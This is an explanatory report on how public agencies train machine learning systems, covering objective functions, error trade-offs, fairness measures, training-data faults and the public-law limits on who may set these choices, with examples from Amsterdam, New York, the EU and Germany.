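# Supervising the training of government machine learning systems and writing legal norms into their objectives

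## What does a public agency decide when it trains a machine learning system?

Machine learning algorithms find patterns in past data and use them to make predictions, without a programmer writing out the rule. Public agencies use them to rank welfare applications for investigation, screen reports of child neglect, identify jobseekers at risk of long unemployment and, more recently, draft text and answer questions. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) describes how the US Social Security Administration predicts which disability claims will succeed and moves those likely to succeed to the front of the queue, while a judge still decides each claim. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI that 41 US federal agencies reported for 2025, five times the number for 2023.

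Before an agency uses a machine learning system on real cases, it chooses which past cases to train the system on, which outcome to predict, and how to weigh one kind of mistake against another. These seemingly technical choices determine which people officials will scrutinize and which they will overlook.

### Learning from past cases

The usual method is supervised learning. For example, a benefit office might want to find applications that contain errors. It gathers old applications as training data. Each one has recorded facts, such as declared income and household size, and a label, which is 1 if an investigator found an error and 0 if not. Training searches for a function *f* that takes the facts *x* and returns a score between 0 and 1 that is high for applications labelled 1.

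The search needs a measure of success. A loss function *L* gives each past case a penalty that grows with the gap between the score and the label *y*, and training makes the average penalty over all *n* past cases as small as it can. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, an introduction for physicists, give the formula:

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,\,f(x_i))$$

The average penalty across the training cases is the objective function, the quantity that training minimizes (or, in other set-ups, maximizes). Cross-entropy, a common penalty for yes-or-no labels, is small when the model's score is nearly right and large when it is confidently wrong. For example, a faulty application that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. The computer works out which small change to the model's parameters (its internal numbers) would lower the average,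 makes that change and repeats. Developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training, because a model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

A concern affects the trained model only if the office expresses it as data, as a penalty or as a limit on the search, however prominent it is in the office's policy documents. The scores also depend on the mix of cases. Duarte and colleagues show that, with cross-entropy, the score approximates the probability that an application with those facts carries the label, in a population with the same proportion of faulty cases as the training data. If half the training cases were faulty and only a tenth of the new ones are, the scores will be too high.

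Once a model can produce scores, the agency still has to choose a threshold, the score above which it acts. Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, with a threshold of 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

### Reading the code and reading the results

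With older government software, programmers had to model reality themselves and write the agency's objectives into the program, as Bell points out. For example, one step of the Social Security disability test uses a grid that gives a yes or a no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity. A lawyer can check a program that applies such a grid line by line against the regulation and identify any cell that is wrong.

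Unlike conventional software, which starts from a written rule, a machine learning system starts from data and infers the rule, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. The training code might look much the same for a benefit office and a hospital, because the two models differ in their learned parameters. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025), in *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem*, conclude that lawyers cannot review such a model line by line and have to judge it indirectly, through measurements of what it does.

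Some models let people see how they reach their scores. Amsterdam deliberately chose one of these and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, none of which named gender or ethnic background. A lawyer could have read the list and found nothing forbidden. But the designers knew that innocent-looking facts can stand in for membership of a group, and only figures on whom the model flagged could show whether these did.

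An abstract legal duty has to become a specific measure for building or testing a model, a conversion that Hanson and colleagues call operationalisation. In their worked example, a team building a bank's money-laundering detector deletes gender from the data, penalises missed laundering more heavily during training and adjusts the outputs to bring the results for men and women closer together. They warn that a good value on such a measure makes it plausible that the system is lawful but does not prove it, because a court will look at the whole case.

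### Counting wrong flags

Suppose the benefit office now runs its model on 1,000 new applications, 800 from people in group A and 200 from people in group B. Caseworkers check every application, flagged or not, so the office knows the truth about each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | 200 |
| With errors | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged by the model | 100 | 60 |
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 30 |
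| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Errors the model missed | 40 | 10 |

The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome, is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Whether the model treats the two groups alike depends on which ratio the office uses to compare them.

| Measure | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 100 of 800 = 12.5% | 60 of 200 = 30% |
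| False positive share | How much of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 60 of 800 = 7.5% | 30 of 200 = 15% |
| False positive rate | Of those who made no error, how many does it flag? | 60 of 720 = 8.3% | 30 of 160 = 18.8% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many made no error? | 60 of 100 = 60% | 30 of 60 = 50% |

Group A does better on the share flagged, the false positive share and the false positive rate. Group B does better on the false discovery rate, because a flag is correct 50% of the time for members of B and only 40% of the time for members of A. A lawyer for someone in group B would cite the false positive rate, a lawyer for the office would cite the false discovery rate, and both figures would be correct. The conflict comes from the groups' different base rates, and better programming would not remove it.

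The same reversal turned up in practice. Amsterdam's first model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants and 53.04% of non-Dutch ones, Lighthouse Reports found. The false positive share was 13.70% against 17.68%, and the false positive rate 25.86% against 43.88%, in both cases to the disadvantage of the non-Dutch. The false discovery rate ran the other way, 39.60% for Dutch applicants and 33.33% for the rest. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of being wrongly investigated evenly, and it thought the false discovery rate too narrowly concerned with efficiency. (The Dutch government's Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists the tool, Smart Check, as out of use.)

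An office that investigates only flagged applications can calculate the false positive share and the false discovery rate from its own files, but not the false positive rate, which also depends on how many unflagged applicants made no error. To learn that number, the office has to check some unflagged applications too.

The purpose of the flag also matters. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing models in public policy, advise agencies to watch wrong flags when the action could hurt people and missed cases when it is meant to help them. If the benefit office used the same model and flags to offer people help with the form by phone, group A would have the complaint, since the model misses 40 of its 80 faulty applications and only 10 of the 40 in group B. But group B fares worse when missed cases are measured as a share of unflagged applications, at 7.1%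 compared with 5.7% in group A.

### Where a norm can enter

If the office dislikes these results, it can intervene at several points. Who controls each point depends heavily on whether the office built the model or bought it.

The earliest decision is what data to train on. Someone chooses which years and districts to include, and whether to use cases from random checks or from investigators' hunches. Amsterdam used past investigations, so any tendency among caseworkers to suspect foreigners more readily could pass into the labels. Developers can also give some training cases more influence than others, which is called reweighting. The agency usually owns the records, but the supplier of a ready-made product chooses what goes into training.

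The agency also chooses the target, which is the outcome it wants predicted. The label is only a measurement of that outcome. The benefit office could try to predict any error, only errors that cost it money, or only deliberate fraud, and each choice would produce a different list of suspects. The gap between target and label can be subtle. Suppose an employment service wants to give training places to the people who would earn least without them. As *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) explains, the service's records for people who took the training show what they earned with it, not what they would have earned without it. The agency chooses the target when a system is custom-built, but the supplier of an off-the-shelf system has usually chosen it already.

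The next decision is how much weight to give each kind of error. The benefit office's model makes 140 mistakes in 1,000 applications: 90 wrong flags and 50 missed errors. A model that never flagged anyone would make 120, all of them missed errors, so an office that counts every mistake the same should switch the model off. The model is worth having only if a missed error is at least about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong flag, and data cannot settle whether it is. Whoever runs the training sets these weights, so the supplier sets them when an agency buys a system.

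A developer can also impose a constraint, a condition the trained model must meet while training optimises the objective. For example, a constraint could require that the false positive share in group B exceed that in group A by no more than one percentage point. Whoever runs the training also controls the constraints, and a buyer can at most write them into the contract.

The threshold is the one control that agencies normally keep. It expresses the same judgement as the weights. If correct decisions cost nothing and the scores are true probabilities, a result in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the best threshold as

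$$t=\frac{\text{cost of a wrong flag}}{\text{cost of a wrong flag}+\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

An office that considers a wrongful investigation three times as bad as a missed error should investigate only when the estimated probability of an error is above 0.75. If it considers a missed error three times as bad, the threshold should be 0.25. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 would make a wrongful investigation about 1.27 times as bad as a missed error, though Lighthouse Reports doubted that the city's scores worked as probabilities. Many agencies instead rank their cases and, as Saleiro and colleagues observe, take as many from the top as they have staff for. The personnel budget then sets the trade-off between wrongful investigations and missed errors.

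Post-training offers another chance to influence a language model. These later stages of training shape how the model answers and what it refuses, and the supplier almost always controls them. Nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, according to Stanford figures that GAO cites, and in 2025 the US government's central purchasing agency signed government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agency that buys a model can add its own instructions to it.

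### Who holds the controls

Agencies developed about half of the AI uses in the 2024 US federal inventory in-house, according to the government's own summary, *AI in Action*. For 2025, Brookings found that contractors were involved in around 63% of the roughly 1,600 uses that came with details, and in 72% of those already in full deployment. Most 2025 entries gave no details, so the figures for the two years are a poor basis for judging a trend. They do suggest that outside firms were involved in most of the systems now applied to real cases.

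In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how much control a college has over software it buys to predict which students will drop out. In their scenario, the supplier controls the choice of facts, the definition of the outcome, the make-up of the training data, the objective and the parameters. The college has the scores, its own records, including students' group labels, and the thresholds. They simulated these limits using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college and tested six ways of making the outputs fairer. The adjustments moved errors between groups without reliably reducing the disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already ahead, because they used a group's size as the sign of disadvantage. This was a simulation based on one college, but a benefit office that can change only a threshold seems unlikely to do much better.

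Buyers often cannot find out what the supplier chose. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 questionnaires that suppliers had completed for a coalition of US state and local governments. Of these, 22 contained little or no useful information about training data (one supplier wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images"), and 21 contained no performance results. Agencies may also be unable to get this information after awarding a contract. Officials at the US emergency management agency told GAO that they could not require the supplier to test the system after the award because they had used an existing contract to meet a deadline.

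Building a system in-house doesn't automatically put the agency's leaders in charge either. The data scientists at the Ontario college used a commercial platform that selected the algorithm, and they could not adjust the selection by hand. Bell expects that specialists with full control will make the decisions about the data and the algorithm, and that leaders may feel less able to manage them than the line officials those specialists replaced. Research on the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reviewed in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), concluded that the developers' design decisions worked as policy choices made without democratic oversight.

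## Who may choose the objective, and what limits does public law set?

If developers' design decisions work as policy choices, it matters legally who makes them. Public law, which governs what state bodies may do and how, leaves policy to legislators and the officials they authorise. It also lets people challenge the result in court.

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) make the best-known argument that trained models fit within these rules. A machine learning system cannot choose its own objective function, so a person has to specify it. They argue that an authorised official who does this is using a tool rather than delegating power. They test this claim against several bodies of US law, including three that bear directly on the choice of objective: the limits on delegating power, the right to a fair procedure and the duty to give reasons.

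### Delegating power to a machine

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may pass some of that power to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have applied this test loosely, upholding statutes that required an agency only to act in the "public interest". An objective function defines a goal far more exactly than that, so Coglianese and Lehr expect that a statute authorising an agency to optimise a stated objective would easily meet the test.

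Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private parties, and a machine might seem even further removed from an accountable official. Coglianese and Lehr answer that a private firm has its own interests, while an algorithm optimises whatever the people deploying it specify. Officials can also reject its output or switch it off. Agencies already rely on outside measurements, and on this view a model is like a thermometer that food inspectors use to work out how cold to keep fish. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*, a federal appeals court let the communications regulator use a private company's audience figures to apply its limits on radio station ownership, because the regulator still decided what served the public interest.

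Most statutes do not mention algorithms, which leaves open whether an agency head may use a model to exercise an ordinary statutory power. Coglianese and Lehr say this is allowed, since agency heads already rely on instruments and subordinates and can overrule both. They also expected courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute allows.

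The comparison with a thermometer works only if officials specify the objective. Unlike a thermometer, which measures temperature whoever made it, a supplier's fraud model measures whatever the supplier decided to count as fraud. Coglianese and Lehr see part of this problem. They warn agencies against leaving the specification to junior analysts, who may not realise how far the effects of their choices reach, and they concede that officials who agree on a broad goal may struggle to agree on an exact objective. But these are warnings about good practice, and in their legal argument they assume that the right people specified the objective.

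### Error rates and the right to a hearing

Due process requires an agency to follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person is entitled to, such as a benefit. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), US courts have weighed the person's interest, the risk of wrongly taking it away and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Coglianese and Lehr expect the risk of error to decide most disputes over automated decisions. They think models have an advantage here because developers can measure error rates on test cases before an agency uses them.

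It is less clear how low the error rate has to be. Courts have usually looked at how often appeals reverse an agency's decisions. They accepted reversal rates of 3.3% in *Mathews* and 4.4% in a later case, and treated rates of around 50% as a substantial risk. In between, judges have called 11.67% a high risk but 18.96% a slight one. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that a test error rate below 5% would probably satisfy a court. They add that reversal rates and test error rates are hard to compare, since many people who wrongly lose a benefit never appeal.

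The answer also depends on whom the agency counts. The benefit office's model in the earlier example wrongly flagged 90 of 1,000 applicants, or 9%. Suppose the office stopped payments automatically whenever the model flagged someone. Then 160 people would lose their money, and for 90 of them, or 56%, the decision would be wrong. A court asking about wrongful deprivations would need the second figure. (Coglianese and Lehr accept that an older case, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, might rule out automatic decisions on state welfare benefits anyway, because it gives recipients a hearing in person before their payments end.)

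Due process protects people much less when a model only selects them for investigation. Bell notes that US law generally does not treat the burden of being investigated as a harm. An agency could therefore choose a crude objective for a model that picks investigation targets without violating due process, even though the burden on innocent people may be considerable.

### Is a good objective a good enough reason?

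The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how US federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this standard, an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. With many trained models, nobody can explain in ordinary terms why a particular combination of facts produced a high score.

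Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can give adequate reasons without that explanation. It would disclose the objective function, the optimisation method and the facts that go into the model, then show that the model does well at an objective connected to the agency's lawful goals. In their view, the reason for a decision is that it serves those goals. A contractor might be able to keep its optimisation method secret, but the agency could still publish the objective, so the public would know why the agency acted even without knowing exactly how the computer reached the result.

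Bell disagrees, arguing that administrative law expects agencies to judge people individually, by criteria announced in advance. He relies on a Supreme Court case, *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. NLRB* (1998). Under the official standard, an employer could refuse to bargain with a union if it had a "reasonable doubt" that most workers still supported it. In practice, the labour board made employers prove that the union had lost its majority. The Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another, however consistently it does so. Bell thinks a trained model puts an agency in the same position, because the standard the model applies differs from the announced one and may make no intuitive sense.

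Bell gives the example of a model in which truck drivers' accidents correlate with their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. An agency that based licences on these facts would exclude many safe drivers for reasons that seem irrelevant to driving, and applicants would work on their credit scores instead of their driving. Bell expects courts to demand an intuitive or causal link between the facts and the danger, and he disagrees with Coglianese and Lehr on this.

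Whether a model's lawful goal is enough to justify its use depends on what the agency does with the score. The agency can reasonably cite that goal to explain why it adopted the system or why it puts likely successes at the front of a queue, but the goal is a poor answer to a claimant who asks why the agency decided that she hid income last March. Bell similarly distinguishes predictions from past events. If a colleague's computer screen is blue 90% of the time, that helps to predict its colour tomorrow, but someone who wants to know whether it was blue at 9:33 last night should ask the person who saw it.

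### Policy made by purchase

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, agree that people make the important choices in a machine learning system, but object that these people often work for the supplier. Agencies buy such systems under procurement rules, which exist to secure a good price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the contract. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts contracts and internal management from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take public comments. An agency can therefore acquire a policy as part of a product without the public process it would need to issue that policy as a rule.

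Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied its algorithm and substantial detail on how developers had built it. In most cases the agencies did not have the algorithm. A defendant in Wisconsin challenged the use of risk assessment software in his sentencing, and the case reached the state's supreme court, but the courts could not establish how the software used gender.

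An older system used by the US Department of Agriculture shows how a design choice can become policy. In 2002 the department relied on it to bar several grocery stores serving East African Muslim communities from accepting food stamps. Signs of suspected fraud included large purchases made minutes apart and purchases for whole-dollar amounts. There were innocent explanations. Women often shopped together, families without transport bought a lot at once, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that someone had to make a policy decision about whether to apply one pattern of fraud to all shoppers or use different models for different communities.

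To work out which design choices deserve a public process, they turn to cases outside machine learning. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a parole board used a scoring table to set a narrow range of months in prison for each combination of offence and score. The board called the table a mere statement of policy. The court held that it would substantially affect people's release and that the public should have had a chance to comment. In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, and an internal memo set the height at eight feet. The court held that the agency could not do this without public comment, because nothing in the regulation led to eight feet in particular.

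A model's threshold is the same kind of number. An agency can't derive a threshold of 0.56 rather than 0.50 by interpreting a statute that tells it to investigate suspicious claims. Mulligan and Bamberger's argument is by analogy, though, and an agency could resist it by calling its scores advisory, because courts require much less process when guidance leaves staff free to depart from it. But courts look at practice as well as labels, and a score that caseworkers almost always follow would be hard to defend as advice.

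### How a court would review "maximise money recovered"

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, applies the arbitrary-and-capricious standard to three hypothetical rules based on machine learning. Under the main test, from the 1983 Supreme Court case *State Farm*, a rule is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence or is implausible.

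Suppose a federal agency has a statutory duty to pay every eligible person the correct benefit. It trains a model to choose claims for investigation, with the objective of maximising money recovered. The value of investigating a claim could be written as

$$v = p\,a-(1-p)\,h$$

where *p* is the probability of an overpayment, *a* is its size and *h* is the cost that the agency assigns to investigating someone it had not overpaid. Maximising money recovered means setting *h* to zero. A claim with a 90% chance of a $200 overpayment is then worth $180, and a claim with a 10% chance of a $5,000 overpayment is worth $500. The agency would investigate the second claimant first, although that person has probably done nothing wrong. If *h* were $600, the first claim would be worth $120 and the second would be worth minus $40, so the order would reverse.

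A challenger would first have to persuade the court to hear the case. Courts leave individual enforcement decisions almost entirely to agencies. But as Mulligan and Bamberger point out, they may review a general enforcement policy. An objective that ranks every claim in the country looks like such a policy. The agency would probably reply that the model is an internal management tool. The US tax authority has similarly described its predictive models as internal enforcement policy that does not require public feedback during development.

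If the court did hear the case, the agency's weakest point would be that the objective gives no weight to the burden on people who were paid correctly. It also gives none to claimants whom the agency has underpaid, although the statute covers them too. In a 1990 case about carbon monoxide monitors in mines, the mine safety agency had analysed how often the monitors would miss a danger but had not discussed false alarms, and the court sent the matter back for better reasoning. An agency that set *h* to zero without explanation would be open to the same criticism.

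The statute determines whether money is a permitted factor. A law about recovering public funds would support this objective much better than a law about paying people correctly. Even with a suitable objective, the agency might struggle to show that it considered everything the statute requires. *Machine Rulemaking* describes a hypothetical statute with three mandatory factors. The agency supplies data on all three, but the trained model could place 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or infer a forbidden fourth factor from the rest of the data. A list of inputs would not reveal either problem. The disclosures that Coglianese and Lehr recommend are therefore evidence about how the agency designed the model, but may reveal little about whether its individual results make sense.

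The agency would also ask the court to defer to its expertise. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court said that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and Coglianese and Lehr expect agencies that use machine learning to benefit from this. *Machine Rulemaking* is more doubtful. An agency that knows a lot about medicines may know little about computer science, and the Court deferred in *Baltimore Gas* because the question was hard, not because the tool was complicated. The decision to count only recovered money is not technical, so special deference seems out of place there, though it would make more sense for an estimate of *p*.

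A bare instruction to maximise recoveries would thus be vulnerable, but an agency could probably save it with a good explanation, for example by showing that another unit looks for underpayments and that an investigation usually consists of a single letter. The court would ask whether the agency had thought about the matter and given reasons, and would not choose a value for *h* itself. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that the agency's record should cover what the system optimises, how the agency chose and treated the data, the assumptions built into the type of model, and how staff work with the results.

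Courts judge the agency's reasoning at the time it adopted the rule, so their review does not cover any later decline in the model's performance. *Machine Rulemaking* proposes annual reports on error rates and odd results, together with a right to challenge an agency's decision to keep using the model. People can already petition an agency to repeal a rule, though courts rarely interfere when the agency refuses.

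### Passenger screening in the EU

European courts have put firmer limits on the systems themselves. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the directive that governs the screening of air passengers (*Ligue des droits humains*, 2022). The directive requires authorities to process a large amount of passenger data systematically, according to the court's summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). As part of the screening, authorities compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals.

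According to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the court held that the word "pre-determined" in the directive rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The court added that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had picked someone out. That person would then lose the right to an effective remedy in court, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

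The first reason would not rule out a model that developers train once, have officials check and then fix, because it no longer changes itself. The second reason might still apply, because a fixed model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the ban debatable. Another Verfassungsblog piece calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning to set the criteria only under very strict conditions. A cautious agency would have officials approve every retraining and would use only models whose matches its staff can explain. The ban on self-learning comes from the wording of one directive, but the right to a remedy applies wherever national authorities implement EU law.

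### Police databases in Germany

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the German Federal Constitutional Court considered how much the legislature must decide for itself. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought software from the US company Palantir to link separate police databases. Police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, roughly 12,000 of them as a precaution against future crimes. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it.

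The court held that automated analysis of stored personal data interferes with people's right to control information about themselves, and that this can be a further interference beyond the original collection of the data. Its seriousness depends mainly on which data and methods of analysis the law lets the police use. If the interference is serious, the police may carry out the analysis only when there is at least an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. A legislature can drop that requirement only if it limits the data and methods so narrowly that the interference becomes much less serious. Neither Hesse nor Hamburg had done this for precautionary analysis. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's continue under strict conditions until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

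It also said that the legislature must itself set the basic limits on data and methods. The legislature may leave detailed technical and organisational rules to the authorities, but it must make sure that they set general criteria in advance, keep reliable records and publish what they have decided.

This is much more demanding than the American requirement of an intelligible principle. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a clear goal makes the delegation lawful. The German states had a clear goal, preventing serious crime, but the court still required the legislature to limit the means. The ruling concerns intrusive police powers, though, and the court's requirements depend on how serious the interference is. The court also did not examine whether the procedural safeguards were good enough for self-learning systems. More rulings may follow, since GFF, the civil liberties group that initiated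 the proceedings, lists complaints about rules in Bavaria and Hesse as pending.

### Where the engineers' discretion begins

The US cases and the two European rulings together suggest the following division of work. It has the strongest support where a court has ruled on a comparable choice, but no court has yet set out the whole division.

| Choice | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose | The legislature, though US courts accept a very general statement |
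| Basic limits on data and methods | The legislature, for intrusive police analysis in Germany; elsewhere often the agency |
| The objective, the weight of each kind of error and the threshold | Accountable officials, who should record their reasons |
| Changes to criteria or weights during use | Officials must at least review them, for passenger screening in the EU |
| The optimisation method and technical settings | Engineers, who should test and document them |

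The hard cases lie between the last rows of the table. Choosing a type of model is often an engineering decision. If two methods have the same objective and one makes fewer errors of every kind on new cases, an engineer can pick it without consulting anyone. But Mulligan and Bamberger describe a predictive policing product, PredPol, whose developers borrowed a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The model assumes that one crime is likely to set off others nearby, and this theory of how crime spreads affects which neighbourhoods the police will patrol.

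Mulligan and Bamberger's reading of *Hoctor* gives a workable test. A choice belongs to officials if it reflects a judgement about values and neither the statute nor technical knowledge settles it. But officials may never learn that such a choice was made. Coglianese and Lehr recommend that agencies publish the other versions of a model that they tried, with each version's predictions. If one version had found slightly less fraud but sent far fewer innocent people to investigators, officials and the public could then see that someone had rejected it.

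## How can an agency oversee the training data?

Officials can choose an objective and record their reasons, but what the model learns also depends on the cases in its training data. Agencies rarely collect these cases for training. They reuse administrative data, the records staff create when they pay benefits, visit families or make arrests. These records show what officials noticed and decided, which can differ from what people did.

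### Outcomes that nobody checked

A benefit office usually finds out whether an application contained an error only if someone investigates it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts, North and South, and 100 from each contain errors. Investigators distrust the North and check half of its applications, but in the South they check only the 100 that look most suspicious.

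| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With errors | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 500 | 100 |
| Errors found | 80 | 40 |
| Errors found, as a share of all applications | 8% | 4% |
| Errors found, as a share of those investigated | 16% | 40% |

The true risk is 10% in both the North and the South. The office has to decide how to handle the 1,400 applications that nobody checked. If it labels them all as correct, the North looks twice as risky as the South, and if it leaves them out, the South looks 2.5 times as risky as the North.

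Let *y* = 1 mean that an application has an error and *s* = 1 that someone investigated it. A model trained only on investigated cases estimates the probability of an error given the recorded facts *x* and an investigation. A model that counts unchecked cases as correct estimates that probability multiplied by the chance of being investigated:

$$P(y=1\mid x,\,s=1)\times P(s=1\mid x)$$

For the North this is 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. The office wants *P*(*y* = 1 | *x*), the risk among all applications with those facts, rather than either of these numbers. Training on investigated cases gives the right answer only if, among applications with the same recorded facts, the investigators' choices were unrelated to which ones contained errors. That is unlikely if the investigators were skilled, because they may have noticed signs of error that were never recorded, such as a nervous answer.

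Random checks help, but collecting more records of the same kind doesn't. If the office checked 200 randomly chosen applications from each district, it would usually find between about 12 and 28 errors in each, and the apparent gap between the districts would mostly disappear. However, the office would also investigate about 360 people who had made no mistake.

### Other faults in the records

Past enforcement can also shape future records. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes police who pay extra attention to an immigrant neighbourhood with average crime. They record more crime there than elsewhere, the figures seem to justify sending more officers, and those officers record even more crime. A model trained on these figures would continue this cycle.

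Sometimes the label is an official's opinion. In the 1980s a British medical school trained a program on its old admission files, labelled by whether staff had admitted the applicant. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program learned the same bias. It still counted as accurate because it reproduced their decisions. Amsterdam's welfare model ran a similar risk because it learned from past investigations.

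Other people are missing from the records altogether. The child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County draws on data from the criminal justice and behavioural health systems. *The Devil is in the Details*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that both systems have long treated communities unequally. A parent who pays a private therapist may leave no trace in a county's health records, while one who uses a public clinic does. The model then has more data that could count against the second parent, even if both look after their children equally well.

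Finally, the training cases may differ from the cases the agency now handles. A change in benefit rules can bring in new kinds of applicants and turn what used to be an error into a correct answer. The old records are still accurate, but only about the programme as it was before the change.

### New York's child-protection model

Several of these faults may affect a single model at New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS). The agency conducts about 50,000 investigations a year and has enough staff to give about 3,000 an extra quality review. Since 2018 it has used the model to choose them. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* reports that ACS developed the model itself after the deaths of two children, with help from academics at two local universities.

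The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), an investigation based partly on an internal ACS audit, reported that the model used 279 variables and drew on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child had been severely harmed. The variables included the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the caretaker's mental health, and the number and length of calls to the agency about the child.

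The years are now out of date because ACS retrained the model in 2025 on closed investigations from 2012 to 2022, according to the city's register of algorithms, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). ACS used about 815,000 observations for training and 205,000 for testing. The register does not state how many variables the model now uses.

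The label is a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. For a child to receive this label, someone has to report the family, ACS has to investigate, and a caseworker has to conclude that the evidence supports the allegation. A child whose abuse nobody reports is therefore counted as safe. The Markup found that people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families. If abuse were equally common in two groups but neighbours and teachers reported one of them more often, the model would predict a higher risk for children in that group. Real rates of abuse might also differ, and an agency can't separate the two explanations using these records.

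The model does not use race as a variable, but the internal auditors accepted that geography could partly stand in for it. The audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", according to the news site Defector, and ACS attributed this partly to real differences and partly to bias in the data. The auditors also concluded that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's old criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. This is only limited evidence in the model's favour, because if recorded harm is a skewed measure of actual harm, a model can score better by reproducing the skew.

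The retraining should help with changes in policy since 2014, which was one of the agency's reasons for doing it. But it brings a new difficulty, because the model had been selecting cases for review since May 2018 and so influenced more than four years of the new training data. A review might add a positive label by uncovering abuse that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, or prevent one by leading to help that stops abuse from happening. Reviewed cases are only about 6% of the total, but they are the highest-scoring ones, where the ranking matters most.

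ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the reviews affect the outcome of a case, and that an experiment was not feasible. A full experiment might be hard to justify, but it seems possible to compare cases just above the cut-off with those just below it, since the families should be much alike.

ACS now also scores families on a separate track called CARES, but the register entry describes the training cases only as closed investigations. If that is accurate, the model is scoring a kind of case it was not trained on. The test cases also come from the same years as the training cases, so they provide little evidence of how the model performs under current policy. For two other ACS models, the register includes a note that no family appears in both the training and test data. It has no such note for this model, and a family with investigations in both sets could make the test too easy.

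A high score has fairly limited consequences. Reviewers and caseworkers do not see it, and staff make all decisions about the family. But a review can lead to more interviews with relatives and other people who know the family. The Markup found that ACS did not tell families or their lawyers that the model had selected the family for review, so neither could challenge the data behind the score.

### What the rules require

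In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act addresses these faults most directly. It applies to high-risk AI systems, including those that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. Developers must document where the data came from, why it was originally collected, how they labelled it and what they assume it measures. They must also check it for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

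In the two-district example, these requirements would help by making the office write down its assumption that unchecked applications are correct. The office would also struggle to argue that the investigated applications represent all applicants. But nobody can count the wrong labels in a dataset when the truth about most cases is unknown. Random checks are the best way to find out how many labels are wrong, and Article 10 does not explicitly require them.

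These duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. An agency that builds a model for its own use is therefore a provider, while one that buys a finished product is normally a deployer. A deployer must make sure that any input data it controls is suitable, but Article 10 does not make it responsible for the training set.

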